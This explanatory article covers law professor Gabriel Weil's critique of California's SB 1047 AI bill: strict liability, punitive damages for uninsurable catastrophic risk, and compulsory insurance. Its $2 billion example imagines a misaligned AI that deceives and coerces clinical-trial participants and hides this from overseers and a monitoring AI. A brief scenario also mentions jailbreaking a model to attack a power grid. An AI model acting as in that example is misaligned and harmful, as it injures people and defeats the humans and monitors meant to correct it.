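# Gabriel Weil's views on California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

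## What was SB 1047, and what did Weil bring to the debate?

Gabriel Weil is a professor at Touro Law in New York who teaches torts, the branch of law under which people sue over injuries and damaged property. California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and very costly cyberattacks. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Weil reviewed it while it was still in the Senate, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, which the legal website Lawfare published on May 8, 2024. He called the bill "an important first step" and considered its rules reasonable, but thought it fell short because developers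 would be liable only if they had failed to take the precautions the statute required.

Most of Weil's research had been on climate change law. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that he had known about the dangers of advanced AI for over a decade through loose ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which have long been concerned with the subject. But he had thought of it as a technical problem and saw no obvious role for a lawyer. He began to reconsider in the early 2020s, and in the summer of 2023 he joined a fellowship called PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). He was the only lawyer in a group of 15 to 20 people, mostly from the social sciences and philosophy. His mentor, Alan Chan of the Montreal research institute Mila, helped him with the technical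 side. By the time of the podcast, Weil had written a paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and he later drew on its proposals in his review of the bill.

Weil moved from climate to AI, and he sees both as problems of externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on someone outside a transaction. A driver does not pay for the damage exhaust fumes do to everybody else, so the price of the trip is too low and people drive too much. Similarly, when a company sells a customer access to an AI model, a third person may suffer the harm. A tax is the practical remedy for pollution that spreads thinly over millions of people, but a lawsuit can serve the same purpose when the harm is concentrated, as in a car crash. This view led Weil to ask who should pay if a model did damage despite precautions, while SB 1047's drafters had concentrated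 on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

### The bill as it stood in the spring of 2024

Senators amended the bill several times that spring, including on April 30, eight days before Weil's review appeared. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version of April 16, has nearly all the features Weil discussed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, covers the March 20 text. The committee described the bill's aim as "guardrails for the most powerful AI models". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, co-sponsored the bill. A coalition of industry associations opposed it.

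Whether a model counted as a covered model depended on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in President Biden's executive order on AI. The smallest machine that met the bill's definition of a "computing cluster" could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, and would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach the threshold.

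A second clause covered models below the compute threshold. It applied if a developer had used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, the bill would still have covered a model that matched that performance with a third of the compute through better methods. Weil thought the clause important for this reason, and pointed out that the federal order had nothing like it. Lawmakers later removed the clause, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported, and by June a model had to pass a cost threshold of $100 million as well as the compute threshold.

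When Weil wrote, no developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations, though he expected the next generation to exceed that figure. Developers have since passed it. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above that level.

The duties in the bill turned on whether a covered model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to bring about one of four kinds of harm:

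- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal if a human did it
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The bill called these harms "critical harm." A capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, so a model that only repeated information found in any library would not have met the test. A capability could still count if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. Weil's summary of the list was slightly broader than the text. He wrote of cyberattacks "or other criminal activity" causing $500 million in damage, whereas the April 16 text limited this category to attacks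 on critical infrastructure and acts by the model itself that would be crimes if a person committed them.

A developer had two ways to comply. The first was to claim the limited duty exemption, open to a developer who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A developer could claim it before training if the planned model would score lower than a comparison model on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. The comparison model had to be either one outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had the exemption. The developer then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer who could not claim the exemption before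 training could test the finished model and try again.

The March text called this exemption a "positive safety determination" and required every developer of a covered model to work out whether it could make one. The April 16 version made that step optional.

Weil wrote that a developer who acted in good faith on a reasonable but mistaken conclusion would not be in violation, and he disliked how heavily this relied on judgments of reasonableness. The April 16 text was somewhat stricter than his summary suggests. The developer kept its protection only if it reported the error within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it had met the full set of safeguards. A developer who had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks got no protection at all. But a risk counted as "reasonably foreseeable" only if another developer of a comparable model, or one of a few public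 or standard-setting bodies, had already identified it by the time of release.

All other covered models fell under the second route, the full set of safeguards. Before training, the developer had to:

- put in place cybersecurity appropriate to the risk, including the risk of theft by well-resourced attackers
- be able to shut the model down promptly
- follow the relevant guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, along with industry best practices
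- write, and then carry out, a safety and security protocol

The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model's capabilities. Before release, it had to add reasonable safeguards against misuse and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure that investigators could trace any critical harm to the model and the user responsible. It could not release the model if the risk was still unreasonable. After release, a senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Weil's review covered the duties before training but left out most of the later ones, which makes the bill look more like a one-time checklist than it was.

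This second route centred on the protocol, which had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. Weil quoted the second assurance. The protocol also had to specify tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and identify the conditions that would call for a shutdown. The April 16 text did not define "reasonable assurance", and lawmakers replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in August.

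Weil called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", as the Senate committee had. The name alarmed programmers who build on open models, which anyone can download and run. In April the definition of a full shutdown included copies on machines in the control of "a person", which left unclear whose machines were covered. By June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) made clear that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

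The bill also protected employees who reported violations, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The state's Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for injunctions, damages and civil penalties.

### From introduction to veto

The governor vetoed SB 1047 less than eight months after it was introduced. The dates and votes below follow the legislature's record, as reproduced by the tracking sites LegiScan (*Votes*, for the spring and early summer), FastDemocracy (for August), and BillSponsor (*California Senate Bill 1047*, for the veto).

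| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| March 20 to April 30 | Senators amend it on March 20, April 8, April 16 and April 30 |
| May 8 | Lawfare publishes Weil's review |
| May 21 | The Senate passes the bill, 32–1 |
| June 18 | The Assembly privacy committee approves it, 8–0, with amendments that remove the limited duty exemption |
| July 2 | The Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, 9–1 |
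| August 15 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, 11–3, with further amendments |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| September 9 | The legislature presents the bill to the governor |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

News reports differ on the Assembly vote. CalMatters (2024) reported it as 48–15, and LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk* reported it as 41–9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name, records 48 in favour and 16 against.

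Weil's May review covered an earlier version of the bill, which had a limited duty exemption and an equivalent-performance clause but no cost threshold. The version that reached Newsom's desk had a cost threshold and no longer included the exemption or the clause.

### The tort law behind Weil's argument

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Scratching a stranger's car with a key is a tort. Tort law compensates the victim and gives everyone else a reason to be careful. Weil told AXRP that when the defendant is a private company, he cares more about the incentive to be careful and regards compensation as "a happy byproduct".

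Courts usually award compensatory damages. If a driver knocks down a cyclist and breaks her leg, these cover her hospital bill, lost wages and pain. In theory, they leave her no worse off than if the crash had never happened. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Under current law these require malice or recklessness, so a jury might add them if the driver had been racing drunk through a crowded street.

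To win damages, an injured person must first show that the defendant is liable, which in most accident cases means proving negligence. A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting is negligent because a reasonable driver watches the road, but a sober, slow and attentive driver who hits someone leaping out from behind a van probably is not, however bad the injury. The carelessness must also have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a foreseeable kind. Weil gives the example of a driver who carelessly cuts off another car, delaying it by 30 seconds. Two miles later, a third car hits the delayed car at an intersection. The crash would not have happened without the delay, but no court would make the first driver pay for it.

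Even without SB 1047, California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its summary of existing law, and AI developers have no exemption. Anyone injured by a developer's carelessness could sue for negligence before the bill, and still could after the veto. The bill would not have taken that right away. Its April 16 text included a savings clause, which added the new duties to those in other laws and left existing rights and remedies intact. Weil considers such clauses essential. He told Filan that without one, judges sometimes conclude that new regulations have displaced the right to sue, which he thought would be "a really bad outcome" for AI.

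Weil wanted California to add strict liability for frontier AI developers, which would make them pay for harm their models caused even if they had carried out every duty in SB 1047. Courts already apply this standard to blasting, crop dusting, hazardous waste disposal and some fireworks displays. A demolition crew that uses explosives, for example, pays for the windows it breaks down the street even if it measured every charge correctly and followed every rule.

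## Why did Weil want strict liability added to the bill?

Weil's argument for strict liability starts from the claim that nobody knows how to build frontier AI systems that are reliably safe. If a proven method existed, the state could require it by law and punish anyone who departed from it. Without one, a developer can adopt every NIST standard and industry best practice and still release a dangerous model. As Weil read SB 1047 in May 2024, a developer who had taken every precaution in the statute would owe nothing under the bill for a catastrophe, so the bill gave it no reason to spend another year, or another billion dollars, looking for a better method. Weil wanted labs to ask what would make their systems safe, and not just "what boxes they have to check" to stop the Attorney General from proving a violation. He thought the gap had done little damage so far, because models at the level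 of GPT-4 lacked the hazardous capabilities the bill targeted, but he thought labs might soon train models that had them.

### The two routes to compliance

Weil's only complaint about the limited duty exemption was that it protected developers who made honest mistakes. He would have held developers liable even if nobody could prove that the particular danger was foreseeable, because the labs understand their systems best. Weil did not mention the April 16 text's narrow definition of a foreseeable risk, but it strengthens his point. The first company to run into a new danger could have kept its protection because nobody else had identified the risk yet.

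Developers on the second route needed a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. After a disaster, the Attorney General would have had to show that the protocol fell short. The state would have a case if research published at the time described the missing safeguard, but it would have little evidence if researchers worked out the safeguard only by studying the disaster. Weil thought proof would be "extraordinarily difficult" in that second situation, and his argument is about such cases, where a well-run lab uses the best methods available and they are not good enough.

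The expert could still reply that the developer should have kept the model off the market if no adequate method was available. The April text supported this argument because it barred training or release while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Weil's description of the bill as a set of specific precautions understates that duty, although his summary did include the bar on training. But a court would have had to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk in a technology with no known safe version, and the state would still have had the burden of proof.

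### One attack under three rules

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine *Noema* later in 2024, Weil imagined that OpenAI does all the standard fine-tuning, testing and red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) before releasing a model. Someone then jailbreaks the model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Most scams would have fallen outside SB 1047's definition of critical harm, so suppose instead that the attacker shuts down a city's power grid, another danger Weil raised in the essay, and does $600 million of damage. The attacker disappears. A grocer whose stock has spoiled and a family whose father died when his ventilator failed want the developer to pay.

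If SB 1047 were the only law, neither could sue. The Attorney General could, but would have to prove that the developer had breached one of its duties, and the developer has extensive evidence that it followed best practice.

Under ordinary negligence law, the grocer and the family can both sue, but they must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the attack. Weil told Filan that if Anthropic and DeepMind used some standard safeguard and Meta did not, Meta's victims might win. But this developer took all the usual precautions, and Weil expects it to escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably not hold. Complying with SB 1047 might even have helped its defence. Courts treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, though not as a complete defence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung,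 *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A developer can also escape liability if a criminal's misuse of its model was unforeseeable, but that would be hard to argue because so many experts have warned of misuse.

Under strict liability, the developer pays whether it tested the model for two months or two years, as long as the victims show that the model contributed to the attack and that their losses came from the danger that makes the activity hazardous. The developer still has a reason to test longer, because more testing might prevent the attack and save it $600 million. Existing doctrine might not go quite this far, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. A model running on the developer's own servers arguably has not left its control, but a downloaded copy has.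 A statute could settle whether strict liability applies in these cases.

### Why negligence law asks so little

Weil doubts that a jury in a negligence case would consider whether the developer should have released the model at all. He gives the example of a man who, driving alone in an SUV with nothing to haul, hits and kills a pedestrian. The court will ask whether he was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the danger to other people or whether he could have taken a compact sedan, even though the SUV's weight may be what killed the pedestrian.

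Similarly, the victims of an AI system could complain that a lab skipped a standard test. Weil does not think they could argue that the lab should have built a specialised scientific system instead of a large language model, or should have waited until researchers understood such models better. If no known safeguard is adequate, those choices matter most. Weil (2025) still held this view a year later, predicting in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts would ask only whether a company had used well-established safety techniques.

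Weil told Filan that product liability, despite its reputation for being strict, would add little. It is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item comes off the assembly line different from the rest. The AI equivalent would be shipping a model with the wrong weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which is not the failure that worries him. For a design defect, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, but nobody has found a safe design. Product liability also would not cover a lab that only used a model internally and never sold it.

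### Would a court treat AI training like blasting?

Weil based his proposal on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, under which a demolition crew is liable for breaking nearby windows even if it took reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Driving is dangerous too, but it fails the second condition because almost everybody does it.

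When Weil applied this test in May 2024, he thought training runs as large as those the bill covered plainly met the second condition. On the first, he thought it hard to deny that building a system carries a highly significant risk if the system could plausibly do more than $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. This argument is persuasive for models with hazardous capabilities, but less so for every covered model. The bill covered models based on their compute, so some might have had no such capabilities, and the limited duty exemption was meant for those.

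Weil did not expect judges to impose strict liability on their own. He told Filan that courts were "unlikely to recognize software development of any kind as abnormally dangerous", although they had the power to do so. Van der Merwe and colleagues also say that courts hesitate to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous. They add that judges consider whether an activity is valuable to society on balance, which would help AI developers.

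Cecil Abungu and co-authors opposed strict liability for AI in *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that even Weil accepted that advanced AI was "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition. They argued that blasting and keeping wild animals differ from AI because their dangers have already materialised and everyone agrees on them, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe.

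Weil replied in a comment that they had misdescribed his view. He had written that "a mechanical application of existing doctrine" was unlikely to produce strict liability. But he also believed that the evidence satisfied the test, and that judges who came to accept the risk of extinction should apply it to AI. The distinction is fair, but the two sides hardly differ on what courts would do if left to themselves.

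In August 2024, Weil wrote in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers change their behaviour because they expect to be liable, and that lawsuits alone might establish the liability rule too slowly (Weil 2024). A legislature can announce the rule before anyone is hurt, which is one reason legislation such as SB 1047 mattered to him.

### Would strict liability hold back innovation?

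Weil called this the strongest argument against his proposal. He replied that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. If a model would earn its developer $3 billion and do $1 billion of expected harm to other people, the company would release it, pay for the harm and keep $2 billion. If the expected harm were $5 billion, the company would hold the model back, as Weil thinks it should. Under a negligence rule, a developer that had taken the standard precautions could release the model in both cases.

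Van der Merwe and colleagues identified a weakness in this reasoning, which is that developers do not earn money from all the good their models do. Suppose that this model also brings the public $7 billion of benefits the company cannot charge for, such as medical discoveries that other people build on, and that the expected harm is $4 billion. Society would gain $6 billion overall, but a company facing $4 billion of liability against $3 billion of earnings will cancel the release. They thought strict liability was more likely than negligence to cause this problem, though they also saw benefits in strict liability and left the best mix of the two for further study.

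Weil answered in August that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI that produce them, because excusing developers from paying for harm subsidizes reckless projects as much as useful ones. He also expected many developers to try making their models safer before giving up on them. If $500 million of extra safety work cut the expected harm in the example from $4 billion to $1 billion, the company could still release the model at a profit.

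This economic reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether governments pay the right subsidies and whether developers can find affordable ways to reduce risk. The second condition is a little hard to reconcile with Weil's premise that nobody knows how to make these systems safe. He would presumably answer that a developer can always wait for better methods. He was content for liability to cause some delay.

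Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, raises a newer objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). Gans models an AI service bought by attackers, defenders and ordinary productive users. In the model, compensation weakens defence and raises the attackers' profits, presumably because a target that expects compensation has less reason to protect itself. Liability can also price out productive users. Gans finds that if access for cybersecurity is fixed and the service is worth providing, a monopoly provider should sometimes bear part of the cost of harm but never all of it. Weil's simpler account of externalities leaves out the possibility that the utility in the power grid example could have strengthened its own defences.

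### Regulation first, or liability first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues published their article in Lawfare sixteen days after Weil's review appeared there. They saw tort law as useful but "subsidiary", and would have chosen regulation if they could have only one. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. A company cannot pay out more than it has. Election interference seldom leaves anyone with the kind of injury that supports a lawsuit. Cases take years, and most settle before a judge can clarify the law. They also feared that the companies most eager to release models would be those that most underestimated the danger, and so would not worry about being sued.

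In his August reply, Weil proposed statutes to deal with the delay, insurance requirements to restrain overconfident companies, and a change to punitive damages for the largest harms. He argued that liability should come before regulation because a regulator must decide how strict to be before a system has failed, while knowing less about it than the lab that built it. A jury can examine a particular failure after it happens. He also argued that regulators can make companies adopt established practices but have few ways to make them search for new ones.

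Weil overstated his critics' position when he wrote that they had acknowledged that only strict liability creates an incentive to search. They wrote that strict liability gives "especially clear incentives" to do more than regulations require, but that negligence liability can do so too, because a company that ignores common industry standards may lose in court. That risk pushes a company to catch up with its industry but does much less to push the leading company further ahead, so Weil's narrower point still holds.

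Van der Merwe and colleagues also made an argument that supports Weil's position. Under a negligence rule, a company may avoid investigating or recording its model's risks for fear that the documents will later help someone sue. They suggested strict liability for some kinds of risk as one remedy. Weil accepted that security rules and direct government help might be needed, because a lab may be unable to keep out a hostile state's hackers however much it stands to lose.

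Abungu and co-authors preferred to keep liability based on fault but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer would have to show it was not to blame, as they said airlines must after an accident. They thought strict liability was unfair because it would make developers pay whatever precautions they had taken, even though nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. Their proposal would have eased Weil's worry about proving that a protocol fell short, but it would not have helped the grocer, because in that case the developer can show that it did everything anyone knew how to do. One commenter replied to the fairness argument that somebody always bears the loss, so the argument works only if it is worse to be unfair to AI companies than to the strangers they injure.

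They also gave strict liability less than a 15 percent chance of succeeding politically, citing economic competition, national security and the lack of expert agreement about the risk. In California, Wiener had already ruled it out. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on May 20, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) said he wanted the bill to be "light touch". He listed several proposals he had turned down as too harsh, including "automatic liability for damage caused (I rejected that)", a licence requirement and a right for members of the public to sue. The letter was a response to developers who thought the bill already went too far, and it did not mention Weil.

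In July, Wiener told the journalist Kelsey Piper in an interview for Vox that some people wanted strict liability and that he had rejected it (Piper 2024). He added that existing negligence law was already much broader than his bill, because anyone could sue under it. Weil could agree and still object, since his complaint was about what a person suing would have to prove. Wiener was reassuring developers by pointing to the limit on liability that Weil saw as the bill's main gap.

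### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can download and modify it. Weil conceded in May that SB 1047 might substantially inhibit such releases. The bill required "appropriate" protection against unauthorised access and modification, and developers might worry that regulators would consider publishing the weights inappropriate. He thought this caution was justified, because a developer should restrict access to its model if it cannot be confident that the model could not cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. He also saw no sense in the United States spending large sums to compete with China on AI while giving China some of its most powerful models for free.

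Opponents expected much the same effect but drew the opposite conclusion. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* called the bill's liability rules incompatible with how programmers had developed and shared open-source software for decades, and predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually disappear. In his May letter, Wiener replied that almost all open-source developers would have no duties under the bill, and that the shutdown requirement ended once a developer had released the model's weights.

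Strict liability could burden companies that release open models more than the bill did. A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back or monitor how people use them, but it might have to pay for any resulting harm. Weil thought a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of Llama 4, an open model Meta had not yet released.

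However, Weil did not think liability could reach every harm from open release. In his August article, he imagined Chinese labs learning enough from Llama 4 to move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responding to the pressure by taking less care and releasing a system that hurts people. Meta's decision would have helped cause the injury, but Meta would not be liable, just as the careless driver is not liable when his victim crashes two miles down the road. Weil therefore suggested that some direct regulation of open models might be warranted. SB 1047 would not have provided it, because its duties depended on what someone could do with a model, not on how the model's release might speed up a race between companies.

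## How would Weil have changed the bill's damages, penalties and insurance rules?

Strict liability settles whether a developer has to pay. Weil also wanted to change how much it would pay, and to make sure it had the money. SB 1047 already gave the courts several remedies for cases in which the Attorney General could prove a violation, and in his May 2024 review Weil called them "reasonable". He listed:

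- restraining orders and injunctions, for violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety
- compensatory damages, punitive damages and shutdown orders, for violations that caused actual harm
- civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the non-labour cost of training the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones

The April 16 text of *SB 1047* (2024) gave courts two further powers that Weil did not mention. A court could order a developer to delete a model and its weights. It could also make affiliated companies pay if the developer had structured itself to escape liability, for instance by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. That rule would not have helped if the harm exceeded what the whole corporate group could pay, the case that worried Weil most.

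When *SB 1047* was introduced in February, it did not mention punitive damages. Weil wrote that legislators added them during the Judiciary Committee's work. He thought the addition greatly strengthened the incentive to comply, because a court could now punish a developer heavily before its system had caused a catastrophe. But the clause gave courts no guidance on when to award punitive damages or how large to make them.

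### Why compensation is not enough

Suppose a developer's assets and insurance could cover at most $40 billion in damages. An accident that did $40 billion of damage would ruin it, and so would one that did $4 trillion, so the developer would have no financial reason to spend money on keeping the smaller accident from growing into the larger one. In *Noema*, Weil gave the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, the damages would come to $10 trillion.

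Weil uses the term "uninsurable risks" for dangers such as human extinction, after which nobody could sue, and disasters that leave no working courts. He told AXRP that a company might like a bet with a 50 percent chance of making it $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, though everyone else would think the bet was terrible.

Weil's solution is to charge the company for the risk of a catastrophe when a much smaller accident reveals that risk. He uses "near miss" or "warning shot" for an accident like this, where the company can afford to pay for the harm.

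### Weil's $2 billion example

In his August 2024 article, Weil imagined an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. The participants become seriously ill and sue. The system is misaligned, meaning it pursues something its users do not want. Its misalignment happens to show in a limited way, but the people who released the system could not have been confident of that.

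In Weil's example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The developer would owe the expected harm from that risk, $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant on top of the $100,000. Weil told AXRP that the plaintiffs perhaps should not receive all of the punitive damages, since their purpose is deterrence.

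The 0.2 percent is the hard part to estimate. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages...*, suggested that experts test the model for specific ways it could cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If those chances were 10 percent and 2 percent, multiplying them would give 0.2 percent. Adding up the expected harm from everything tested would give a minimum, because the experts might have missed some ways.

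The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer could have seen it at the time of training or release. Weil wanted the experts to use the accident to help decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their probability estimates. Jurors who have just heard from 100 injured people may find it difficult to judge the risk without hindsight.

Weil also wanted legislatures to change how the law values death. In almost every state, a victim's relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can recover the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil pointed out that under a strictly literal reading of this rule, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He did not expect courts to go that far, but he thought juries would award too little for catastrophes unless the rule changed.

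### What if the near miss might never happen?

The August example treats the lawsuit as certain to arise. If there were only a 10 percent chance of the clinical trial going wrong in this visible way, a developer deciding whether to release the system would expect to pay 10 percent of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil's 2024 paper has a formula that can correct for this. The punitive damages for one plaintiff, S, are:

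S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, $2 billion in the example. CP is the harm this plaintiff suffered. CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause, allowing for the chance that it would cause none. If the trial is certain to go wrong, CT is $10 million, each plaintiff's share of CT is one hundredth, and each receives $20 million, as in August. If the trial has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, CT falls to $1 million and each plaintiff's share rises to a tenth, so each receives $200 million and the developer owes $20 billion in all. The developer's expected payment is still $2 billion, the full cost of the risk.

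Weil explained CT inconsistently, however. He defined it as expected harm, but later in the same post he wrote that estimating it really meant working out how much harm the system had "actually done". On the second reading, CT would be $10 million no matter how unlikely the accident had been, and the award would stay at $2 billion. The first reading fits his purpose better. He did not want a developer to be able to lower its expected punitive damages by making near misses rarer while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged, and under the second reading it could halve them that way.

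The last part of the formula directs more money to injuries when precautions against them would also do more to reduce the uninsurable risk. EP measures this effect for the plaintiff's injury as an elasticity. If halving the expected injury would halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the payable harm. Suppose a system is expected to do equal amounts of harm through deception, with an elasticity of 1, and through simple dosage errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. Of the $2 billion, the victims of deception would receive about $1.67 billion and the victims of dosage errors about $330 million. The developer would therefore gain more by preventing deception.

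The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler scheme, in which a fixed formula would increase punitive damages with each listed warning sign that was present. Weil thought the formula arbitrary and doubted that it would limit juries' discretion as much as Hanson hoped. But Weil told AXRP that a legislature could write a formula into law if someone found one with values that juries could estimate more easily.

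### The legal barriers

Existing law would not allow the $2 billion award, because a developer that tested its system carefully has not shown the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require. The US Supreme Court has also held that constitutional due process limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but the ratio in his example is 200 to 1, or 2,000 to 1 in the version with a 10 percent chance. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that might have happened but did not.

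Weil argues that the malice requirement fits poorly with the main reason for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone sometimes deters too little, whether the defendant was careful or reckless. Decades earlier, the scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a related argument that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts did not adopt it, and Weil told AXRP that nobody should expect them to adopt his argument either. He thought judges could treat AI training as abnormally dangerous without changing the law for other activities, but could not relax the rules on punitive damages for AI alone.

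A state legislature could remove the malice requirement by statute. Weil thought a statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court's concern that defendants have fair notice of what they might owe. That is plausible, but it does not remove the limit on ratios.

By contrast, the final text of SB 1047 allowed punitive damages only under section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice means either intending to injure the plaintiff or "despicable conduct" in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed or approved the wrong, so an engineer's private doubts about a safeguard would not be enough.

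In Weil's example, the developer would probably have owed no punitive damages under the final bill, because the AI system, not the company, deceived the volunteers. Weil had asked for guidance on when punitive damages would be available, and the legislature provided it by adopting the requirement he wanted to abolish. The April text did not include that requirement, though a court might have applied the ordinary California rule anyway. The final text contained no instruction for juries to consider the size of an uninsurable risk.

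Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, shared Weil's aim but doubted his method for both practical and legal reasons. Trout expected courts to produce improvised and widely varying estimates of risk, and thought companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety work. Weil answers that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are not biased in one direction. This argument works if there are enough cases for the errors to average out, but if there are only one or two, a developer could reasonably treat the award as a matter of luck.

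### Penalties tied to risk

Weil did not see why the bill based its civil penalties on what a model cost to train. The cost is easy to calculate and gives some idea of how large a penalty must be to get a company's attention, but he thought it might be only weakly related to the danger.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, excluding labour, the largest penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If the model created the $2 billion risk in Weil's example, those penalties would be 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent of the expected harm. A developer who saved $50 million by skipping a required safeguard could pay either penalty and still save money, if it faced no other consequences. But a developer who spent $1 billion training a much safer model could owe $100 million for a first violation.

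Weil wanted the state to base penalties on some measure of risk, though his review did not propose a formula. Such penalties would have an advantage over punitive damages, because the April text let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for a violation that had injured nobody. But the state would still have to prove the violation, and courts would need a way to avoid charging a developer for the same risk through both a penalty and punitive damages. The final bill kept the 10 and 30 percent limits but applied them to the market price of the computing power used in training, which was no closer to a measure of risk.

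### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wanted developers of models that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption to buy liability insurance. A state agency would set the minimum coverage, which would be higher for models with more hazardous capabilities. In his February 2024 summary, he proposed that the coverage required to train a model depend on the capabilities its developer expected, and the coverage required to release it depend on the capabilities found in testing.

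Insurance would serve two purposes. First, it would help compensatory damages deter larger harms. A developer with $2 billion has little reason to care whether an accident does $2 billion of damage or $8 billion. If it must carry $10 billion of cover, its insurer will charge more for a system that might do the greater damage.

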